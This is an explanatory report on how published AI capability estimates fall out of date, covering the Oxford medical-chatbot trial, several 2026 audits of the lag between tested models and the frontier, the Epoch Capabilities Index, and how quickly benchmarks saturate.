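# How licensing and availability keep outdated AI capability estimates in policy debate

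## What makes a capability estimate out of date?

A capability estimate is a claim, based on some measurement, about what an AI system or AI in general can do. Legislators, journalists and researchers use these estimates when they argue about how to regulate AI and where to use it. The measurements can take a year or more to reach them, while developers release new models every few weeks or months. By the time anyone quotes an estimate, it may describe a system that its developer has already replaced. Such an estimate is out of date because it was correct for the system tested, but people now read it as a description of current systems.

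### The Oxford health-advice study

*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, published by Axios in February 2026, gives an example. Researchers at Oxford University had found that AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that participants had used only OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, and Meta had released Llama 4.

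In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, any source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who worked with a chatbot did much worse. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

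An estimate like this has five parts: the model version, the test date, the task, the score, and the elicitation, meaning the settings that draw out a model's ability (prompts, tools, reasoning mode, supporting software). Some of these were omitted almost immediately. The authors' own web summary lists "OpenAI's GPT" and "Meta's Llama" without version numbers. Their press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), gives neither a model version nor a test date. In it, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, concludes that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician."

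Reporters did somewhat better than the press release. Reuters (2026) opened with a sentence about "asking AI" and named the models further down. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) follows the same pattern, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* also names all three models. The fullest account is a New York Times article that The Star ran as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Its headline is in the present tense, but readers learn well into the text that participants had used the chatbots about a year earlier and that OpenAI had phased out the model they used. Most of the news coverage therefore included the qualifiers, but in the paragraphs that people are least likely to reach or repeat.

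Academic citations from some months later show a similar pattern. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) repeats both headline percentages to the decimal place and attributes them to "LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots), without naming a model in that sentence. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026) does name the three models but calls them "frontier LLMs", which they had long ceased to be. The 94.9 score is easy to repeat because it is short and precise, and readers see nothing in the number that prompts them to ask which model it came from.

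The Oxford study is not unusual in this respect. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to read 18,574 papers that test language models. They also coded a sample of 231 papers themselves and used it to correct the model's count of how conclusions were worded. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusion about AI in general. Only 18.4% of the full texts they could process give the date of the test. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclose whether the mode was on. Much of the missing information is absent from the full text too, so a journalist or civil servant who went back to the paper would not find it.

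Gringras and Salahshoor use an invented case to show how a narrow test can become a broad claim about AI without anyone reporting anything false about the experiment. A team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with reasoning off and no tools or web search. The abstract says "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper changes "LLMs" to "AI", and a clinician who reads only the abstract draws a reasonable conclusion from it.

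### How researchers compare models

Most capability estimates come from benchmarks. A benchmark compares models by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred exam questions or a collection of software bugs to repair. It stops being useful once the best models all score near the maximum, which the research group Epoch AI estimates usually takes one to three years.

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and here it means publicly available ones unless the text says otherwise. Placing a model relative to the frontier is awkward when old and new models have taken different tests. The Epoch AI answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which merges 41 benchmarks into one score per model. The method relies on overlap. Some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, and their results show how much harder the second is, which then allows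 a comparison between models that share no test at all. Epoch AI fits all the results to one formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 0.5.

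The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The index also shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

The index gives a rough measure of how far the models in the Oxford study are behind newer ones. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-4o scores about 129 and the larger Llama 3 model 122.6, while GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. (The same data date Llama 4's release to April 2025; Axios dated it to 2024.) The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is about 24 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out nearly fourteen months apart. By July 2026, when *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* appeared, the best public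 model scored 162.5. However, the ECI measures general ability across many tests, so a 24-point gain doesn't show whether people with a headache now get better advice.

Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. Epoch AI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of competition-style mathematics problems with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The model scored 78% with extended thinking and 36% without it. If a report gives either score without the setting, readers cannot tell whether a later score of 60% would be progress.

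### Dated observations and present-tense claims

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), Carlo Iacono, a researcher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, treats the problem as partly grammatical. Iacono contrasts two sentences that report the same result. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" is a dated observation that names the system and the time. "Large language models achieve 68%" presents that result as a claim about a population that keeps changing.

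The first sentence describes a fixed subject at a fixed time, so if it was true when written, no later release can make it false. The second describes a group that changes with every new model, and its verb implies that the result still holds, so a new release can make it false even if the data haven't changed. It was also poorly supported on the day of publication, since one model's score is weak evidence about models that nobody tested. The class-level wording therefore generalizes the result across both models and time, and only the generalization across time gets less reliable with age.

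Even the careful sentence leaves out the task and the elicitation, and "GPT-4o" may not identify the exact model. Companies update the model behind a product name and sometimes route requests to a different one. Iacono notes, for example, that Anthropic reported that requests to its Claude Fable 5 model could go to Claude Opus 4.8 if they triggered a safeguard. Of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit, seven identified the tested version precisely. Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a range of subjects, so the count illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

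A stale estimate can still be accurate for the system tested. Later OpenAI releases, for example, don't change what happened when Bean and colleagues' volunteers used GPT-4o. A wrong estimate is inaccurate even for the system tested, and can be so on the day it comes out. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how benchmarks can err in both directions. They can overstate ability when a model has trained on tasks that closely resemble the test. They can understate it because drawing out a model's best performance is expensive, and few teams can afford to do that hundreds of times. Replacing an estimate with a newer one does not fix either problem.

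An outdated conclusion may still be true, since a newer model might fail in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any of the tests in their collection, so their audit shows how far behind the tested models were but not how many of the conclusions would change.

### Why some claims age faster than others

Iacono distinguishes model age from claim currency, which people often confuse. Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. For the Oxford study, this is about 21 months, counting from GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Claim currency is how well a conclusion is still supported after models and products have changed. Assessing it requires judgement about what the conclusion depends on. A 500-day-old study can still be the best source on the system it examined, while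 a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if it is reported as a finding about "AI" without the test set-up.

Age is only one measure of how out of date a capability estimate is. Of two models that are both 200 days old, one may have had one successor and the other five. A company can also add web search, memory or tools to a model without changing its name.

To judge currency, Iacono sorts claims into four types. The table sets each beside a finding from the Oxford study.

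| Type of claim | How fast it ages, on Iacono's proposal | Example from the Oxford study |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Fast, after a major successor | Models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases |
| Behaviour of a deployed product | Fast, when the product, its policies or the means of access change | Chatbots gave advice on incomplete descriptions of symptoms |
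| Error patterns and mechanisms | Varies; a pattern may outlast the score | Small changes of wording, such as adding "suddenly", changed the advice |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slowly, though the model remains part of the cause | Participants did not know what information the chatbot needed |

Rankings go out of date fastest, because a single release by a rival can overturn them even if the tested model hasn't changed. Scores and claims about what AI can or cannot do go out of date almost as quickly. Iacono cites SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, where OpenAI's models went from 33.2% with GPT-4o to 74.9% with GPT-5, although the test set-up also changed. Findings about whether patients trust a chatbot, or how a clinic fits one into its working day, last longer because they depend on people's habits and on institutions, which don't change with each release.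 Iacono's scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that different reviewers would sort claims the same way or that the types age at the speeds Iacono expects.

The finding in the last row of the table, that participants left out symptoms, may also be out of date, even though it is about human behaviour. Omissions matter less when a chatbot asks the right follow-up question, and The Star reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, current ChatGPT models are roughly six times more likely to ask one than the earlier version. If that's right, the finding may have aged because the product changed.

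There is still good reason to be slow to retire the result. Bean and colleagues found that neither multiple-choice benchmarks nor simulations with artificial patients could have predicted the failures they saw with real users. A higher benchmark score for GPT-5.2 is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Settling the question would take another trial with volunteers and a newer model.

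### Why old estimates persist

OpenAI replied to the Oxford study with internal data, which a spokesperson described to a newspaper. The study is older, but it was a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* by researchers who don't sell a chatbot, so a cautious official would understandably cite it. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies, and anyone who shares that view will discount a company's figures, however recent.

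Distrust is one of several possible reasons why old estimates stay in use. Journals are slow, testing the best models costs money, and researchers return to the models and benchmarks they already know. Licences and access limits may also matter, because a company's terms can restrict what outsiders test or publish, while older test results are often free to copy and reuse. Gringras and Salahshoor name publication delay, the cost of access and poor reporting as possible causes of the lag in research, but do not estimate how much each contributes. The lag itself is well established, but there is far less evidence about how much of it licensing causes.

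In the Oxford study, the delay between testing and publication accounts for much of the model's age. GPT-4o was about 21 months old when the study appeared, and the volunteers had used it roughly a year earlier. It is harder to tell whether licences and access limits explain much of the rest, in this study or in the wider debate.

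## How far behind the best models is the published research?

The model in the Oxford study was 21 months old at publication, which is typical of randomised medical trials and somewhat old for research on language models in general. Researchers measured this lag in four audits in 2026 and got typical figures of about nine to eighteen months, depending on which papers they counted and how they dated the models. In the largest audit, the median paper's model was about ten ECI points below the best one available, a little less than one model generation, though that figure depends heavily on an assumption about when the tests took place.

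### The gap in capability

For the largest audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Gemini". They retrieved 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Medicine is the largest field, and the others are law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a mixed group of other subjects.

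Many papers test several models, so the authors count only the one with the highest ECI score. This is generous to the papers. A study that relies on GPT-4 throughout and adds GPT-5 for one comparison counts as a study of GPT-5. For each paper they then calculate:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

A paper that tested GPT-4o (about 129 points) when GPT-5 (150 points) led the index would have a gap of 21 points.

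The test date is hard to establish because most papers leave it out. Where it is missing, the study assumes the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. It uses 180 days because that is close to the typical time between submission and publication in the fields it covers.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. The average difference between successive generations in a product line is estimated at about 12 points. Seventeen percent of the papers tested the best model available on the (mostly assumed) test date, while a quarter had a gap of at least 16.72 points.

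The gap also grows by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The frontier itself rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so researchers did move to better models, but only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier moved. (The paper's abstract gives 10.85 points for the median and 5.53 for the yearly growth. The figures here come from its results section, which has the fuller analysis.)

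The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The gap probably dipped in 2024 because GPT-4 was the most-tested model that year and few rivals had yet overtaken it by much. Journal articles had a median gap of 12.63 points, compared with 2.91 for preprints on arXiv, the main server where computer scientists post papers before peer review.

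### Why the assumed test date matters

Only 746 papers in the analysis state a usable test date, and their median gap is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. For the others, the result depends on the assumed date. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with different assumptions:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year (ECI points) |
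|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, but its size varies almost fourfold.

For journal articles, 180 days is probably too short, because it covers the wait between submission and publication but not the time between running the tests and submitting the paper. Iacono, who noted test dates where papers gave them, lists two studies by the same lead author that put Persian medical exam questions to the same three models in September 2025. One appeared that December and the other the following May. Another team asked ChatGPT about the nature of science in October 2024 and published in February 2026, more than fifteen months later. The Oxford study took about a year. If a year were usual, the median gap would be 3.83 points,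 close to the 3.52 for papers with known dates. That would mean many researchers chose a model fairly near the frontier, which then fell further behind while they wrote up their results and waited for publication.

However, papers that state a date may not be typical. A date appears in 28% of full texts in medicine but only 5% in coding, and researchers who report dates carefully may also be more likely to test recent models. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. According to the audit, the differences between the rows also shouldn't be treated as the effect of peer review, since the rows use different assumptions and slightly different sets of papers.

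The 3.52-point figure is the best evidence of how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests, at least for papers that give the test dates. For a policymaker who reads a paper on the day it comes out, the more relevant figure is the 14.84 points in the zero-day row, which is a rough estimate of how far behind the tested model is by then. The gap is larger still for anyone who cites the paper a year later.

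### Which models researchers tested

The lag is easier to see in the models tested most often each year. The counts below include only the best model in each paper, and those for 2026 cover only the first few months.

| Year of publication | Most-tested model | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (713 papers) | GPT-4 (581) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (1,354) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (894) |
| 2025 | GPT-4o (1,199) | GPT-4 (1,148) |
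| 2026 | GPT-4o (258) | GPT-4 (206) |

GPT-4o was still the most common choice in early 2026, nearly two years after its release. GPT-4, the second most common, was almost three years old.

The counts for GPT-3.5 are less reliable, because many papers say only that they tested "ChatGPT", a product that has run on a series of models. Gringras and Salahshoor treat "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo when a paper gives no further detail. On that basis, 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

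In 119 of the 189 papers checked whose full text names the model, the researchers had used a stronger model than this rule assumed, and never a weaker one. Correcting those papers left the overall median at 10.45, but most papers that say only "ChatGPT" give no such detail. Leaving out every paper that mentions "ChatGPT" without a version lowers the median to 7.49. Assuming instead that researchers always used the best model ChatGPT offered to any subscriber lowers it to 2.21. That assumption is too generous, because many researchers used older models than they could have. Of 75 papers with tests run after GPT-4o's release and a model named in the full text, 46 used a model older than GPT-4o.

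The collection is also incomplete. After checking a sample of records that their search had missed, the authors estimate that they found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. The missed papers tested slightly older models, if anything, so a fuller search would probably not have eliminated the gap. The two human coders agreed on a paper's main model in only 72% of cases, which under the registered plan meant stopping to revise the coding. The authors continued anyway, and later used the highest-score rule instead of the coders' judgement. Choosing the weakest scored model in each paper, rather than the strongest, would raise the median to about 14 points.

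### Tier lag

Researchers can also fall behind by choosing a weaker model from an up-to-date family. Companies usually offer several versions at once, such as GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Gringras and Salahshoor call the resulting shortfall tier lag:

tier lag = ECI of the best qualifying sibling − ECI of the tested model

A sibling qualifies if it belongs to the tested model's family, came out within 90 days of that model, was already public at the time of the test and has a higher ECI score. Such a sibling existed for 4,014 papers, with a median tier lag of 12.63 points.

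Tier lag is always positive because only a sibling with a higher score counts. If a paper tested the best model in its family, there is no such sibling, and the calculation excludes it. The median therefore shows how much capability researchers gave up when a better sibling existed. It is not evidence that they generally prefer weaker models, as the study that reports the median acknowledges.

The size of the tier lag is uncertain. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, they are 91 days apart, which puts the pair outside the 90-day window and lowers the median lag to 8.54. On another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the median is zero. The overall gap is more robust, since it stays positive on that index and on a third that ranks models by users'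 preferences.

### Missing details and broad conclusions

Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain machine-readable full texts for only 4,766 of the papers they studied, about a quarter, partly because of paywalls and licensing. They calculated the low disclosure rates for test dates (18.4%) and reasoning mode (21.2%) from these full texts.

How often papers report other settings varies widely. Nearly 72% of the full texts describe how the researchers worded their prompts, but among those on models that can use tools, only 5.6% report whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 report every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026, while the share that gives a test date shows no clear trend. Papers in leading journals seem to give dates more often. An earlier check cited in the study found a query date in about half of 159 medical papers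 from such journals.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts contain a class-level claim (one about AI in general). This figure includes an upward correction because the software used to classify the abstracts missed about a quarter of the class-level claims that human coders had identified. The estimate is 50.2% using one coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% using the other's.

The trend is more worrying than the level, because conclusions were getting broader just as the tested models were falling further behind. Among 222 hand-coded papers, the share making class-level claims rose from 42% for those published up to 2024 to 60% for those from 2025 and 2026. A class-level claim can still be justified. The audit counts a study of many recent models and a study of one old model in the same way if both abstracts refer to "LLMs", though the first has much better grounds for the claim.

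In fields where a comparison with human performance would be expected, 8.9% of papers combined a gap of at least 12 points, weak or undisclosed settings, and a class-level claim with no human comparison. Under a looser definition, which requires either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison rather than both, the share is 36.8%. Papers with negative findings did not test clearly older models than papers with positive findings.

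### The lag in medical research

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures the gap in medicine by time rather than capability. It analyses 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. The researchers used fixed text patterns to find model names in titles and abstracts, and could calculate a lag for 5,775 records. The lag is the number of quarters between the release of the newest model family a paper names and the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

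Some of that rise would have happened anyway. Once a company stops updating a model family, the family ages by one quarter every quarter, so the mean lag goes up even if researchers keep studying exactly the same mix of models. To separate this ageing from changes in what researchers study, the authors built a counterfactual. They took each family's share of the papers in 2023, kept those shares fixed for the whole period, and let only the lag within each family change. Under those conditions the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual growth was 0.329 per quarter, which gives:

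offset = 1 − (0.329 / 0.753) ≈ 0.56

Researchers offset about 56% of the ageing by moving to newer models (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%). An offset of 100% would have kept the lag constant, and 0% would mean that researchers never changed which models they studied. The lag also grew, though more slowly, among model families with a release in 2024 or later.

Gringras and Salahshoor's method of dating models introduces errors in both directions. A family name gets the date of the family's latest release before the paper appeared. A 2026 paper on "GPT-4" therefore gets the date of GPT-4.1, from spring 2025, even if the researchers used the original GPT-4 from 2023, which makes the lag look too short. "ChatGPT" with no version counts as GPT-3.5, last updated in early 2023. The full texts they checked suggest that this is often wrong, which would make the lag look too long. The 2,070 records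 that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters, so any error there could matter a lot. The list of releases also stops at the end of 2025, so 2026 models look slightly older than they are.

### Do trials lag because they are slow?

In data from Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. An obvious explanation is that trials take a long time, since researchers have to get approval, recruit participants and follow them up before peer review starts.

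The paper argues that the choice of model matters more than the slowness of trials. It counts a model family as active if it had a release in 2024 or later, and as discontinued otherwise. By this definition, 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. The paper reasons that if slowness were the problem, trials of active families should lag too, but their models were only about two days (0.02 quarters) older than those in other studies of active families. It concludes that researchers could fix much of the problem, for instance by picking the newest model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can swap the model.

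This comparison includes only 22 trials and, as the paper acknowledges, can't rule out some effect of trial length. I would give the comparison less weight than the paper does because of how the paper dates the models.

Half of the 22 trials name GPT-4. A trial that began with GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in late 2025 would be assigned GPT-4.1's release date, so the measure would miss most of the delay that the comparison is meant to detect. The same rule would give the Oxford study a lag of three quarters, although GPT-4o was seven quarters old.

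The figure for discontinued families has a related problem. If a team started a trial with GPT-3.5 in mid-2023, while OpenAI was still promoting it, and published in 2025, the trial counts as a study of a discontinued family, even though the model may have been a reasonable choice at the start. Trials that mention only "ChatGPT" also fall into this group, whichever model they used. So although trials with old models mostly tested discontinued families, the data don't show that those trials would have been equally out of date if they had finished sooner.

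Only half of the trials that named a model gave a version, access date or similar detail, compared with 83% of studies that compare models with one another. The authors conclude that nobody can tell which version the other half tested, but they searched only titles and abstracts, so some of those trials may give the version in the full text.

### Forty papers in detail

Iacono examined far fewer papers but published the coding for each one. The 40 records appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and the newest model tested in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. The remaining record is a report from OpenAI. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor.

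The oldest model, at 939 days, was GPT-4, in a study that tested it as a marker of written exam answers. The researchers ran most of that study in 2023 and published it in October 2025. A study of dental exam questions came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. In a study of students' views on a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, the researchers used GPT-5 to polish the paper's language but didn't test that model. Preprints can be out of date too. In three that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

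Only three of the 40 studies clearly re-tested their findings on a newer model. A study on treatment advice for prolonged epileptic seizures added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the month of publication. Another ran medical cases through successive OpenAI models up to GPT-5, and DevBench, a coding benchmark, updated its results in the third version of its preprint. A fourth study included a late test on another model but did not present it as an update.

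We can't use these proportions to estimate how common re-testing is in the field, because Iacono picked the papers by hand rather than drawing a representative sample. Iacono searched with ChatGPT's help, without a fixed search procedure or a second coder, and changed the direction of the search whenever a subject or model family seemed to be missing. The results therefore depend partly on what Iacono was looking for. With more preprints, for example, the overall median would probably have been lower. The fact that all 40 papers include an OpenAI model may also reflect the search as much as the field.

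### How the measures compare

A larger audit, *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), covers 1,845 publications up to 28 November 2026 that compare language models, and reports a median model age of 474 days.

| Audit | Papers with a measured lag | What the lag measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668, many fields | Capability gap to the best public model at the time of the test | Median 10.45 ECI points |
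| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775, medicine | Time from the named family's latest release to publication | Mean 6.08 quarters in mid-2026 |
| Iacono | 40, chosen by hand | Time from the newest tested model's release to publication | Median 281 days |
| *When Technology Outruns Science* | 1,845 comparative studies | Time from model release to publication | Median 474 days |

Much of the difference between Iacono's 281 days and the larger audit's 474 may come from preprints, which make up 35% of Iacono's records but only 8% of the larger audit's. The figure for Iacono's journal articles alone is 395 days, which is closer to the larger audit's.

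The audits' results also seem to conflict on whether the lag is still growing. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, the median model age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 482 in 2024 and 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. The mean in the medical audit was still high in mid-2026. The difference may be partly because a few very old models can raise a mean without affecting the median. In the larger audit, the tenth of publications with the oldest models used models at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 days old in 2026.

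A model's age in days is a poor guide to how much better the current models are, because age and the capability gap can move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2024 the median model age almost doubled, while the median capability gap that Gringras and Salahshoor measured fell from 12.63 points to 2.21. The two audits cover different papers, but a plausible reason is that GPT-4 was getting old but was still close to the best model available. In 2025 the median age rose by only 75 more days, but the capability gap jumped to about 14 points because newer models had pulled ahead.

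### What the audits cannot say about causes

None of this explains why the lag exists, because the researchers worked from published papers, which rarely say why a team chose a particular model. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much to test as a smaller one from the same company, for the same amount of text, but they decline to divide the gap among delay, cost and other causes. In the abstract, they write that about a quarter of the gap fits within the delay expected from peer review and three-quarters falls outside it. In the body of the paper, however, they caution that subtracting a typical publication delay from the gap doesn't reveal the effect of peer review, so the three-quarters figure is not a safe estimate of what cost and access contribute.

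They originally planned two analyses that would have come closer to answering the question. One would have compared positive and negative findings while accounting for authors' affiliations, a rough indicator of access to models. The other would have measured the gap against the best model that researchers could reasonably afford, rather than the best model overall. They ran neither, because their final data did not include affiliations and they lacked past prices for the models. Neither they, Bin Tareaf and colleagues, nor Iacono recorded the licence or contract terms that applied to each test, so their data can't show how much of the lag those terms cause.

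## How long does a benchmark stay informative?

A study can test the newest model and still give an outdated picture if its benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best models. A test that separated the best models in 2023 may give the best models of 2026 nearly the same score. How long this takes depends on the range of ability the test covers and how fast models improve. Plausible figures run from about one year to nearly six, and nobody has estimated a general rate at which benchmarks become uninformative.

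### What counts as saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close but not near the limit, the benchmark is stagnant, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead on it. Matching human performance doesn't count as saturation, since models can still differ above that level.

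To measure saturation, they compare the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark's public leaderboard:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The standard error is roughly how much the gap between the models could vary by chance, given the number of questions. If the gap is small compared with the standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

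On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The paper puts the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

That standard error is larger than the usual formula would give because the authors replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. Math-500 therefore counts as having about 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which is low on the paper's scale.

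The index also leaves out half of the definition. It uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so a high index can mean either saturation or stagnation. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep questions from leaking, has an index of 0.99. Its top models have similar scores, but those scores are only about 79%.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts depend on how the index is calculated. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated it with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that about half are saturated.

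*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler rule and counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that standard, 27 of 52 benchmarks were saturated, including nearly all of those released before 2025. The similar proportions are partly a coincidence, because the two methods measure different things. LiveBench, at 79%, would be unsaturated under the 80% rule.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. This difference isn't statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, treats it as only suggestive. The high rate among the youngest benchmarks is more striking, since it means many stop distinguishing between the best models within two years.

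Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to find out what makes some last longer. When they analysed the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with size is partly built into the saturation index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less prone to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also sixteen months younger on average.

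In the study, benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones after years of use. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation. The study's suggested explanation is that developers can learn the style of a test, and tune their models to it, without seeing the questions.

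The evidence on curation is moderately good, although Akhtar and colleagues warn that differences in the benchmarks' ages may still explain part of the effect. The evidence on privacy is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, or eight according to another version of the paper. Either number is too small to rule out a useful benefit from privacy, and a private test still prevents a model from memorising the answers.

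### Two meanings of "half-life"

People sometimes speak of a benchmark's half-life. One way to define this precisely is as the age at which half of a group of benchmarks are saturated. Some benchmarks are too new for anyone to know how long they will last, so estimating this age requires survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live.

Suppose three of ten benchmarks saturate in their first year. Two of the remaining seven are only a year old, so they can't contribute to the estimate for the second year. Of the other five, two saturate in that year. The estimated share still informative after two years is 7/10 × 3/5, or 42%, so the half-life is somewhere in the second year. Counting the unsaturated benchmarks would give 50%, because it would treat the two young ones as if they had survived a second year.

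The 60-benchmark study doesn't provide such a half-life because it is a snapshot and doesn't record when each benchmark became saturated. Its rates for young and old benchmarks fall on either side of 50%, but that isn't enough to put the half-life between two and five years. The study also left out benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards. Researchers may have abandoned some of those because they were saturated, so excluding them could make old benchmarks look more durable than they are.

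The other approach starts from a single benchmark and asks how long the best models take to cross the range in which it separates them well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes this range to run from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. In the ECI formula, the expected score is 80% when α × (C − D) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and 20% when it equals −1.39. The width of the range is therefore:

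range in ECI points = 2.77 / α

A benchmark with a steep slope (a large α) clearly distinguishes similar models but covers a narrow range. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 and covers about 13 points. WeirdML, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08 and covers about 35 points.

Dividing a benchmark's range by the yearly rate of progress gives the number of years it stays informative. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The rate for earlier, non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

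| Benchmark | Range (ECI points) | Duration at 14 points a year | Duration at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | About 13 | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| Invented example | 28 | 2 years | 4.7 years |
| WeirdML | About 35 | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |

These figures are illustrative, not a universal decay rate. The limits of 20% and 80% are a convention, and progress on a particular skill can be faster or slower than progress on the index as a whole. The period also starts when the best model reaches 20%, which may be well before or after the benchmark's release. Still, experience from 2023 is a poor guide to how long a new benchmark will stay informative, because at the newer rate the best score rises from 20% to 80% in less than half the time.

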